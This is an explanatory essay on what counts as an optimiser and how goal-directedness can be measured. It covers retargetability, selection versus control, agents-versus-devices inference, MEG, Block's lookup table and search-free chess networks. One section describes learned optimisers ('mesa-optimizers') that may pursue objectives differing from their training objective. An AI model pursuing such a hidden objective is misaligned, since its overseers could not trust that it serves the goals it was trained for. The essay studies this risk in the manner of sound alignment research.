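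Flint replies in *The ground of optimization* that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, but that the question of which part does the optimising often has no answer. He compares it to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump really makes a car move. The pump is only one of the parts a car needs to move.

This may be right about the search for a single part responsible for everything, but we can still rule some parts out. One reader of *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* suggested checking whether a part detects the state of the thing it supposedly optimises and can act on what it detects. Filan's liver detects changes in his blood and would respond if he drank too much, but it can't detect changes in his bank account. If he lost his job, he would look for another one, while his liver would carry on as before.

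Flint thinks some systems divide more neatly than others into an optimiser and the object it acts on, and he calls this property duality. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is clearly the optimiser and the vase is the object. The robot can still move the vase if someone knocks it to a new position, but slight damage to the robot's circuits can stop the whole process. A growing tree doesn't divide this way, even into its DNA and the rest of the tree. Every cell has a copy of the DNA, so damaging a few copies makes little difference. DNA also needs the rest of the cell to make proteins, and the rest of the tree to gather water and light.

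Flint's other measure is retargetability, which is how small a change would make a system pursue a different outcome equally well. Changing a few values in the robot's memory can make it take the vase somewhere else. No change that small will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. The tree is in between, because all its cells would need the same genetic change for it to grow leaves of another shape.

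A system can be easy to retarget without being general, so the range of possible targets matters as well as how easily one can change them. Turning a thermostat's dial gives it a new target, but only another temperature. A chess program built around a general planning method might need only new rules and a new objective to play draughts, whereas one made entirely of chess-specific tricks would need rebuilding.

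Another way to locate an optimiser is to change one region of a system and see whether the optimisation disappears. The test is useful, but it can pick out a part that is not an optimiser or miss one that is. Removing a person's liver stops them from earning money, although the liver was not optimising for money, and a backup can hide the loss of a real optimiser, as in Filan's Go game. The result also depends on the surroundings, since a robot that works well in a warehouse will not do much at the bottom of a lake.

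Changing the target without destroying the ability is more informative. If altering one memory location makes the robot move the vase to a new place, that location affects which outcome the robot pursues, but it is not the whole optimiser. Flint warns against treating a robot's memory as the true source of its optimisation, because a stored target does nothing without the machinery that acts on it.

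### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that the word "optimiser" covers two different kinds of process. In selection, a process can try many candidates and get feedback on each, and only the final choice matters. For example, an algorithm might try thousands of bridge designs and output the best. In control, a system has only one attempt and must steer as it goes, as a heat-seeking missile does.

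The difference affects how we measure optimisation power. We can compare the bridge algorithm's result with a definite list of possible designs. For the missile, we have to decide what else could have happened, which again raises the problem of choosing a baseline. We may also have to guess the objective, since a controller need not store one.

Selection often takes place inside control. A chess program has to win a game in which it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by comparing many possibilities. Its search can be excellent within its model of the game and still fail if the model leaves something out. We would judge the program as a selection process by how well it finds good moves in the model, and as a controller by whether it wins.

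Demski is unsure where the line between selection and control falls. He considered defining selection as optimisation in which only the end result matters, but natural selection, which he regards as an obvious case, doesn't fit. Its intermediate steps seem to matter too. He also suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. The chess program supports this suspicion, since both descriptions of it are useful.

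### A process and its product

Sometimes one optimisation process produces another. Natural selection produced people, who plan and invent much faster than it does. It doesn't follow that natural selection is intelligent, since Deep Blue's programmers built a superhuman chess player without being superhuman players themselves. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having a slow outer process, such as survival and reproduction, which trains a faster inner one. The inner process needs far fewer trials but can end up pursuing the wrong thing.

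In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, is an optimiser by this definition because it searches for network settings that perform well. The resulting network doesn't have to be an optimiser. For example, training optimises an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier itself generally doesn't search for anything.

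If the network searches for outputs that score well on an objective of its own, it is a learned optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a "mesa-optimizer". Its objective may differ from the one used in training, because training keeps whatever performs well rather than installing a goal directly. After training, the network's output depends only on its own workings. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favours reproduction, but it produced brains with other aims, and some people decide not to have children. Plants, by contrast, follow responses that natural selection has fixed, without trying to achieve anything.

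Hubinger and colleagues use the term "learned optimiser" for the whole trained network, not for a small agent inside a larger one. The network is not part of gradient descent in the way a liver is part of a person. Gradient descent is more like natural selection, which produced the liver but is not part of the body.

Hubinger and colleagues also separate the objective that a system uses internally from the one that its behaviour appears to serve. Even a brick has an objective of the second kind, the trivial one of behaving like a brick. Their definition of an optimiser depends on what happens inside the system, so it is close to the causal reading of intentionality. *Selection vs Control* objects that this definition excludes plants, and perhaps missiles that steer by a fixed formula, although these can be powerful controllers. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary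 or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

Biologists face a similar problem when they talk about agents. The University of Bristol's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) introduces a book in which the philosopher Samir Okasha examines "agential thinking". This usually means treating an organism as if it were pursuing survival or reproduction, with its traits as strategies. Veit (2021) points out in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* that people also talk about evolution itself as an agent, "mother nature", who chooses the best traits.

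Okasha separates treating an organism as an agent from treating mother nature as one. Treating an organism as an agent requires unity of purpose, meaning that its traits work together towards the same overall goal. A gene that spread itself by making the animal less fertile would break that unity. He thinks organisms meet this condition more readily than genes or groups. Treating mother nature as an agent has a different weakness, which is that natural selection reliably produces well-adapted organisms only under restrictive assumptions.

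Gardner (2019) notes in *The agent concept is a scientific tool* that Okasha surveys several notions of agency, including goal-directedness, flexible behaviour and being well adapted. The differences matter because a plant can be well adapted, with all its parts contributing to reproduction, without anything in it representing reproduction. We can use unity of purpose to identify which whole a part serves, but it doesn't make the part or the whole a learned optimiser.

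### Four tests on a route planner

Suppose a robot delivers parcels on a university campus. Its route planner stores a map and a destination, compares possible routes and outputs the shortest. Other components steer the wheels, detect obstacles and decide what to do if nobody answers the door. The planner is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition because it searches for options that score well on a stored objective, even though it was written by programmers rather than produced by training. Four tests can help show whether it is also pursuing deliveries.

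An engineer could first give the delivery robot's route planner a new target. If it finds a good route to an address it has never received before, it is using the destination rather than repeating a fixed route. If it can also find the quietest route when asked, it is retargetable in a second way. Neither result shows that the planner is trying to deliver parcels, because it would also plan a route for an empty robot. If it kept producing the old route, it may have stored that route, or the engineer may have changed something it doesn't use.

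Next, she could try a new domain. Success on the map of another campus would show some breadth, but only within route planning. Packing parcels into a van is a better test. If the planner can't do this at all, it is specialised. If it succeeds only after she has rewritten the packing problem as a map, with arrangements as places and moves as roads, its search method is general, but she has represented the problem for it. The result would be good evidence of a general optimiser only if the planner learned to represent the new problem by itself.

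The third test is an obstacle outside the planner's model, such as a locked gate that the map shows as open. A planner on its own would keep recommending the route through the gate. If a camera detects the locked gate, another component marks the path as closed, and the planner finds a detour, then the robot as a whole has recovered and the planner has done one job within it. But if the planner itself noticed the lack of progress and looked for solutions, including ones that aren't routes, such as asking a porter for the key, that would be evidence that it was pursuing the delivery. If the robot doesn't recover at all, it is less robust than it seemed.

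Finally, the engineer could remove the planner. If deliveries stop, the robot needed the planner, but it also needs its battery, which does not search for routes. If deliveries continue because the robot falls back on stored routes, the planner was not essential, although it may still have been searching for good routes whenever it was running. She could also run the planner by itself on an office computer. If it still finds the shortest path across the campus, the search takes place inside the planner, but the planner will not act to get the parcels delivered.

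## Can the degree of intentionality be measured from behaviour?

An engineer can give a route planner a new destination or run it on a separate computer, but someone watching a wild animal or using another company's AI system may see only its inputs and outputs. These should be enough to measure intentionality on the descriptive reading, under which a system is intentional to the extent that attributing goals and beliefs to it predicts its behaviour. Several researchers have tried to quantify this. Their main difficulty is that almost any behaviour fits some goal. Even a lectern, in Dennett's example, "wants" to stay where it is. A good fit therefore means little without a baseline for comparison.

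### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes the same system in two ways and compares how well each accounts for the system's behaviour. As a device, the system is a rule that gives the probability of each next output from the inputs and outputs so far. As an agent, it is a goal plus a planner, and the observer assumes that it usually takes one of the best actions for its goal but sometimes makes a mistake.

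The comparison has four steps:

1. List the possible devices and give each a starting probability.
2. List the possible goals, give each a starting probability, and work out the best actions for each goal in every situation.
3. Calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under each device, and take the weighted average, D. Do the same for the goals to get A.
4. Apply Bayes' rule. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is A ÷ (A + D).

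The averages matter because a long enough list of devices will always include one that fits the behaviour perfectly. But the starting probability is divided among all the devices on the list, so the one that fits gets only a small share.

Suppose a robot moves around a floor of 100 cells, arranged in five rows of 20. It starts in the tenth cell of the bottom row and moves right ten times, which takes it to the corner. The observer considers devices that turn zero, one or two times during the ten moves, and thinks each number of turns equally likely. "Always go right" is one of the four devices that never turn, so D is 1/3 × 1/4, or 1 in 12. The observer also considers each of the 100 cells as a possible goal, with a planner that takes a shortest route. Only the corner fits the robot's path well, so A is about 1 in 100. D is about eight times A, which favours the device description.

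Now suppose a wall five cells long and two cells high stands on the bottom row, just before the corner. The robot starts on the far side, goes up two cells, right six and down two, and again ends in the corner. A is still 1 in 100, because this is the only shortest route and the planner can work out the turns from the map. The device description has to specify the turns. There are four possible first directions, three new directions at each turn, and 36 ways to place two turns among ten moves, which makes 1,296 devices. D is therefore 1/3 × 1/1,296, or 1 in 3,888, and the odds are about 39 to 1 in favour of the agent description.

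The detour favours the agent only because of which devices the observer considered. A device that always keeps the wall on its right would make the same ten moves. If the observer had given that rule a starting probability of 1 in 10, the odds would have favoured the device by about 10 to 1.

### What happened on the grid

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices react to whatever is directly in front of the triangle and to its last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 100 trillion different rules. Their agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

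The scores below are negative natural logarithms of A and D, so the lower score is better. A difference of about 7 means odds of roughly 1,000 to 1.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
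| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

Most of these results match what a person would say. The triangle that took 66 steps still counts as an agent, because the blue balloon is hard to reach just by reacting to nearby cells.

The result for turning at walls is weaker than it looks, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals the experiment compared with the simple rule. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that one might say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but think it seems less like an agent once one knows the rule.

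The result for changing balloons depends on the observer's extra assumption that agents can switch goals, with a probability that falls over time. Without this assumption, the agent score worsens from 30.3 to 92.1, and the device has the better score.

The random triangle is classified as a device with 92% probability. But giving each move a one in four chance would score 138.6, which is better than either description. So a high probability of being a device doesn't mean that the device description is good, and may only mean that the agent description is worse.

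### Beyond the grid

The same reasoning applies informally to Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "heat when it is too cold", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without any search, is a strong case for the agent description because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while the mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A system can therefore count as an agent by this method even if it doesn't compare alternatives when it acts.

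Orseau and colleagues also consider treating every computer program as a device, and halving a program's starting probability for each extra bit of length. This removes the need to choose a short list of devices, but one of the programs will contain a planner. Suppose the shortest planner is 1,000 bits long. An observer could then redescribe any agent as a device by adding at most 1,000 bits, so the evidence for an agent could never exceed that, however long the observer watched.

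They could weaken this limit by penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty wouldn't count the time an agent description spends planning, so almost everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the goal. This may be reasonable, but we can't determine from the system's behaviour how large the penalty should be.

### Comparing with random choice

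MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that they serve a particular utility function, compared with guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a system that makes a series of decisions and can see the state of its surroundings, it is:

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log p_β(action) − log(1/n) ) ]

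- n is the number of actions available, so log(1/n) is the score for a random guess.
- p_β(action) is the probability of the system's action if it pursues the utility function with "rationality" β. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β rises it chooses the best action more and more reliably.
- Σ adds up the decisions, and E averages over what the system actually does in the situations it meets.
- The maximum means that the observer uses whichever β predicts best.

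Varying β allows for agents that pursue goals imperfectly. For each level of success, the formula uses the most random behaviour that would achieve it, which minimises assumptions about how the system behaves otherwise.

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right, equally often, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choice averages 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess scores log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options.

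Unlike several of the measures of optimisation discussed earlier, MEG stays the same if every utility is doubled or increased by 100. It is zero if the system can't affect what it supposedly wants. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for wanting cheese, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could put a minus sign on such scores.

The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, so a system that scores higher on a longer task isn't necessarily more goal-directed.

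MEG and the comparison of agents with devices can give different results for the same behaviour. The robot that moved right ten times across an empty floor looked more like a device. But no other sequence of ten moves would have taken it to the corner, so if the utility function rewards being there after the tenth move, the robot gets the maximum MEG of 10 × log 4, or about 13.9. Dennett wanted the intentional stance to give us predictions we couldn't already make. Orseau and colleagues are closer to this because they test the agent explanation against a simple mechanical rule, which is harder to beat than the random guesses used by MEG.

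### When the goal is unknown

Often an observer doesn't know what goal to test. We might suspect that a video recommender is trying to change its users' tastes, but not know in what direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG for a whole class of utility functions and take the highest score. For the mouse, if all that matters is whether it gets the cheese, there are only three utility functions to consider: it likes getting the cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care.

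They tried both versions on a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along the top row and wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. The agent gets a reward for reaching a goal region. They extended this region from one square to four and measured the best possible behaviour for each size.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG with the real goal | MEG with an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
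| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the score is measured against the real goal, it mostly falls as the goal region grows, because more kinds of behaviour would succeed and success is therefore weaker evidence of a goal. When the goal is unknown, the score stays high, because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the real one does. An observer who assumed that the best-fitting goal was the real one would be wrong about what the agent was rewarded for.

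If the class includes the real goal, the score for an unknown goal should never be lower than the score for the real one. It is lower in the first row because the search for the best utility function can stop too early and so gives only a lower bound.

Mistakes also strongly affect the MEG score. In a separate experiment on the same grid, behaviour that departed from the best action a tenth of the time scored 2.4 with the real goal and 26.1 with an unknown one. This is probably because the formula treats serious mistakes as much rarer than minor ones, whereas these mistakes were random and could just as easily lead over the cliff. MEG therefore depends on an assumption about how agents make mistakes, as well as on their goals.

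### Goals that fit anything

An unrestricted search for goals would be useless, because every deterministic behaviour is the single best behaviour for some combination of a goal and an environment. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* by describing an environment in which the system will fail forever unless it behaves exactly as it does. They think this is a challenge for any attempt to detect agents from behaviour, including the one by Orseau and colleagues.

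Any behaviour is optimal for the goal "do exactly this", so being optimal for some goal is not a useful test of intentionality. This is less of a problem for a method that penalises complicated goals, because describing that goal takes about as long as describing the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues instead exclude goals that are about the system's own actions, because otherwise every deterministic system would get the maximum score. For the same reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

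Restricting the possible goals considered creates the opposite risk, because the score will be too low if the observer leaves out the system's actual goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as evidence of goal-directedness, and warn that a low score may only show a lack of evidence.

They also prove that MEG often can't separate a final goal from a means to it. If the mouse's moves affect whether it gets the cheese only through where it ends up, its score for ending up in particular places must be at least as high as its score for getting the cheese. One advantage is that an observer can find evidence of a goal for next week in what the system tries to bring about tomorrow.

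### Reading states as beliefs

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) test an interpretation of a machine by its consistency rather than its predictions. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a problem in which each action brings some reward and the solver receives only imperfect signals about the hidden state of the world. Biehl and Virgo take a machine whose internal workings they know and try to match each of its internal states with a belief about the hidden state of some POMDP. For the interpretation to hold, the machine's next state must match the belief that Bayes' rule gives whenever a signal arrives, and its output must always be the best action for its current belief.

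Their example uses a decision problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine stores one number between 0 and 1 and receives signal 1 or signal 2. It outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. We can read the number as the machine's probability that the hidden state is "1" rather than "2". If the number is 0, the machine changes it to 0.25 after signal 1 and to 0.67 after signal 2. These are the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for Sondik's problem, and the choice of action follows his solution.

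The beliefs have to be consistent, but they don't have to be true. A machine built for Sondik's problem would pass even if someone connected it to a different world and it did badly there. MEG would penalise it for this if the utility function concerned results in the real world. The hidden state and the reward are part of the interpretation, so neither has to exist in the machine.

This approach gives a yes or no rather than a degree. It is strict because a system that reasons only approximately fails the test, and no animal is likely to update its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. The test can also be far too easy to pass. A stone can do only one thing, so we can interpret it as certain about a world with one possible state and as always taking the best available action. McGregor and colleagues admit that their related framework doesn't determine which of many permissible interpretations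 is more natural or useful.

The approach also requires knowledge of the internal dynamics, which Biehl and Virgo call a strong assumption, so it is not a measure from behaviour alone. An alternative, *Active Inference* by Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), builds beliefs and preferences explicitly into a model and grades the model's agency by how much its actions can affect its expected observations.

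### Is any of this objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a metric like MEG measures how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property that the system has by itself.

Some of their examples concern goals that are out of reach. If a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that contains none, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. They conclude that any agent would count as directed towards anything it cannot influence. MEG gives the mouse a score of zero, but they reply that zero is also the highest score available there, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. This seems to misread the score, because zero means that the behaviour provides no evidence either way. The example does show that a mouse can score zero even when it is very determined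 to find cheese.

In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the observer records only whether the mouse ends up in the hole, its choices make no difference, so it scores zero. If the observer also records the route, the mouse may score more. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how we describe the situation.

Their argument about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, some protein in the cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can always add another condition to the goal. Offering the mouse a different food can sometimes rule out some of these possibilities, but others will still fit what it does.

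They also object that the models assume one agent in a passive world. If two mice can see each other and compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse walking away from the cheese might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the observer must first decide whether the mice are competing or cooperating, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

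*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more broadly that we can't say whether something is an agent until we have chosen, for example, where it ends and its environment begins, and what counts as the source of its actions. The paper calls these choices a reference frame and considers them arbitrary.

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that agency would then be a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. That follows, at least in part, but it isn't a reason to think the claim is false.

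### Relative or arbitrary?

Measures of goal-directedness depend on the choice of devices, goals and starting probabilities, but two observers who make the same choices will get the same result from the same path. In this respect, the measures are like speed. A car may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the road and zero relative to its passengers, but once we choose the frame there is only one correct answer.

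Speed depends on the frame of reference, but we have a formula for converting it from one frame to another. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* leaves a precise mathematical account of its frames to future research. Without that account, the best we can do is change the frame and see how much the result changes.

Orseau and colleagues considered four possible goals for the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon. If the observer considered 400 equally likely goals, and the extra ones didn't fit the path, the odds would still favour the agent description by about 9 to 1. The odds would be even at roughly 3,800 goals, or at about 390,000 for the triangle that took 66 steps. The conclusions therefore depend on the observer's list of goals, but they would hold even if that list changed a lot.

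Some conclusions depend on which explanations of the behaviour we consider. We can classify the triangle that switched balloons as an agent only if we allow agents to change their minds, and the robot's detour looks less like evidence of a goal once we consider that it may have been following a wall. Our assumptions can also change how systems compare. When MacDermott and colleagues measured goal-directedness on the windy grid using the real goals, the best behaviour for a one-square goal scored twice as high as the best behaviour for a four-square goal, but the scores were about the same when they treated the goals as unknown.

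Relativity is therefore harmless if reasonable observers would get the same answer from different lists and they state their lists before looking at the behaviour. An observer who chooses the list afterwards can get almost any answer, as can one who ranks the outcomes afterwards in Yudkowsky's measure. Rajcic and Søgaard take a similar view. They don't think the measures are fundamentally misguided, but they ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the methods only in suitable settings. They prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations of many agents. But someone would still have to decide which patterns count as persistence or as pursuit of a goal, so the answer would still depend on the observer's choices.

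### Same behaviour, different workings

Even if everyone agreed on the frame, a score based on behaviour would miss differences that have no effect on behaviour. The calculation by Orseau and colleagues uses only inputs and outputs, and MEG uses only how likely a system is to take each action in the situations it meets. If two systems do the same things in the same situations, both methods give them the same score. The two thermostats described earlier, one with a metal strip and one with a small computer, would therefore score the same.

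Kagan and colleagues make a similar objection to judging agency by behaviour. One of their examples is less convincing. It compares agents that seek reward with agents that seek variety, which can perform equally well. However, the agents that seek variety behave much more diversely, so an observer who looked at more than the final score could tell the two apart.

Giving the same score to systems that behave identically is correct on the descriptive reading, because there is nothing further to measure. It is a serious limitation on the causal reading, because the score can't be used to tell whether a represented goal produced the behaviour.

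MEG also covers only the situations a system meets. Two systems may act alike in all of those situations but differently in a new one, where the first keeps pursuing its goal and the second repeats a habit. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing a system's circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do in their causal definition of an agent, might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

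Looking inside a machine does not automatically solve the problem either. A second machine for Sondik's problem could store the complete list of signals it has received and look up the right action for each list in an enormous table. It would never calculate a probability, but it would still pass both of Biehl and Virgo's tests, because we can match each list with the belief that someone who had received those signals ought to have.

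## Can a system be highly capable without goals of its own?

A large enough lookup table could match a calculating machine at Sondik's problem, and a far larger one could hold a conversation. The philosopher Ned Block described a conversational table of this kind to show that a machine might talk as sensibly as a person without thinking, and it is still the clearest example of capability without goals.

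People use examples like Block's table to argue that a highly capable system without goals of its own is logically possible, that one could be small enough to exist, or that somebody is likely to build one. The table supports the first claim, but the other two are much stronger and need different evidence.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a judge and a machine typing sentences to each other for an hour. They can type only a limited amount in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep the machine's personality consistent, they might write its replies as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

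When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It carries on like this for the whole hour.

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means thought or reason, not the ability to get results with limited resources. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are not evidence that he is brilliant, because the grandmasters came up with the moves.

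We could predict much of what this machine types by attributing Aunt Bertha's beliefs and wishes to it, so it has a great deal of intentionality on the descriptive reading. But it has almost none on the causal reading, because it only matches strings of sentences and never represents anything that its replies might bring about.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, rather than its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. One possible fault in that behaviour is that the machine can't discuss this morning's news, but Block had already answered that someone stranded on an island for 25 years couldn't either. The machine is built to have a sensible reply to anything said during the hour-long test, so it is hard to see what fault the judge could find.

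### How big would the table be?

Block starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences. Block then supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

A smaller machine would store one reply to each remark the judge might make at each point in the conversation. Even this machine becomes impossible within minutes of conversation. By Block's figures, it needs 10¹⁵ replies for the judge's first remark and 10³⁰ for the second. By the fourth remark it needs 10⁶⁰, which is more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth, and by the sixth it needs more replies than there are atoms in the observable universe.

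Restricting what the judge can say helps only if the conversation is short. If the judge had to choose each remark from 1,000 options, a conversation with five remarks would require about 10¹⁵ stored replies, which a large data centre could hold, but one with ten would require about 10³⁰.

Block replies that his argument doesn't depend on size. He is attacking the idea that being intelligent just means being able to answer sensibly, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what a word means.

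If a real machine can talk sensibly for an hour about anything, it isn't using Block's table, which would be too large to build. It must be working out its replies from something much smaller, which it can do only by exploiting regularities in language and in the world. So it has more intelligence than Block's toaster, but we can't conclude that it has goals, because a compact system could produce sensible replies without representing an outcome and choosing words to bring it about.

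One could respond to Block by adding a resource limit to the definition of intelligence, so that a system must avoid exponential growth in the work it does. Block thinks this leads to a dilemma, because a cleverly compressed version of his machine might count as intelligent if a system only has to postpone that growth, while human beings might not count as intelligent if a system has to avoid it altogether.

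He also describes a machine with no table, which imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body. He thinks this machine isn't intelligent either. But it is a worse example of capability without goals, because if a person's goals are patterns in their brain, the simulation contains matching patterns, and these help determine what the simulated fingers type.

### Searching now or having searched earlier

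A system of realistic size can avoid comparing its options if the work of finding good answers happened earlier. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes two kinds of optimiser by when this work happens.

In direct optimisation, a system compares candidates against an objective at the time of acting. Faced with a situation s, it chooses

a* = the action a with the highest U(s, a)

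where U scores how good each action would be. A chess engine that looks ahead does this for every move. In amortised optimisation, the system learns a mapping from situations to answers, and the optimisation takes place during training:

θ* = the settings θ with the lowest Σ L(f_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

- sᵢ is an example situation and aᵢ is a good answer to it.
- f_θ is the mapping, usually a neural network with adjustable settings θ.
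- L measures how far the network's answer is from the good one, and Σ adds this up over all the examples.

Given a new situation s, the network calculates f_θ*(s). The objective U doesn't appear in that calculation, so the system can give good answers without representing what makes them good.

The word "amortised" means that the time spent on initial computation is spread over many later uses. Suppose a route planner needs one second to compare the routes for a delivery. Solving 100,000 sample deliveries takes 100,000 seconds, and training a network on the solutions might take another 100,000. If the network then plans each delivery in a thousandth of a second, it saves time overall after about 200,000 deliveries.

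An amortised system is limited by its examples. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best solution, whereas an amortised one would only make the best possible guess at what solutions like those in its data look like. Millidge imagines asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves a problem nobody can solve today. The training data contains no such book, so better training would make the model better at writing what people currently imagine the book might say.

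He applies the same distinction to systems that learn from reward. An amortised system repeats and generalises behaviour that earned reward in the past, without working out how to get more. Many of the best systems combine both approaches. AlphaGo uses learned mappings to suggest promising moves and then searches among them. People also act on habit when tired or distracted, and plan when a problem is new and important enough.

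Training an amortised system might still produce a learned optimiser, since the best way to predict a solution is sometimes to search for it. Millidge thought this search would be difficult within a single pass through a network, which has a fixed number of steps. But he noticed that a language model can get more steps by writing text and reading it back. Developers have since relied heavily on this in "thinking" models. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists these models' larger computing budgets among the possible sources of new capabilities. The limits of a single pass are therefore less reassurance against learned optimisers than they were in 2022.

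### Chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of how far amortised optimisation can go. The researchers took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, spend a twentieth of a second estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken about 24 years to compute one after another. The researchers then trained a network with 270 million adjustable settings to predict these estimates.

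To play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate, without examining the opponent's possible replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

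The network sometimes failed to win positions where it had a forced win. Its training data scored every forced win as 100%, so it couldn't distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five. It also had no memory of which win it had started on, so it sometimes switched between them until it drew or even lost. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move whenever the five best options all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed that they were winning, so the published ratings include a little help from search. Someone who assumed that the network wanted to win would have predicted its moves correctly most of the time, but not in some of the positions where winning was easiest.

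Scoring every legal move is itself a small amount of direct optimisation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner example, a network with 191 million parameters trained for the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. The network can choose a move in one pass without scoring the alternatives separately. Playing this way, it was rated 2374, compared with 2299 for the older network, and used less than a fiftieth of the computation. Its rating rose to 2466 when it scored every legal move.

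It is less clear how these networks compare with the best human players. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that another Leela network won all five games against a player rated above 2100, who would be well short of a grandmaster. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master" to "grandmaster", because nobody has tested such networks in slow games and online ratings run higher than ordinary tournament ratings.

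Search still makes a large difference, and the engines at the top of the rating lists all use it. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, an older Leela network was rated 2292 by itself and 2858 when it could run 400 simulations before each move. On the usual interpretation of chess ratings, the version with search should score about 96% of the points against the version without it.

### Who did the searching?

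The natural objection is that these networks avoid search only because another program did it for them. Stockfish searched possible continuations to label the training data. Leela's networks learn from games in which a search chose every move, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that they learn to predict how often the search examined each option. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a strong engine to start with and is unlikely to do much better than it.

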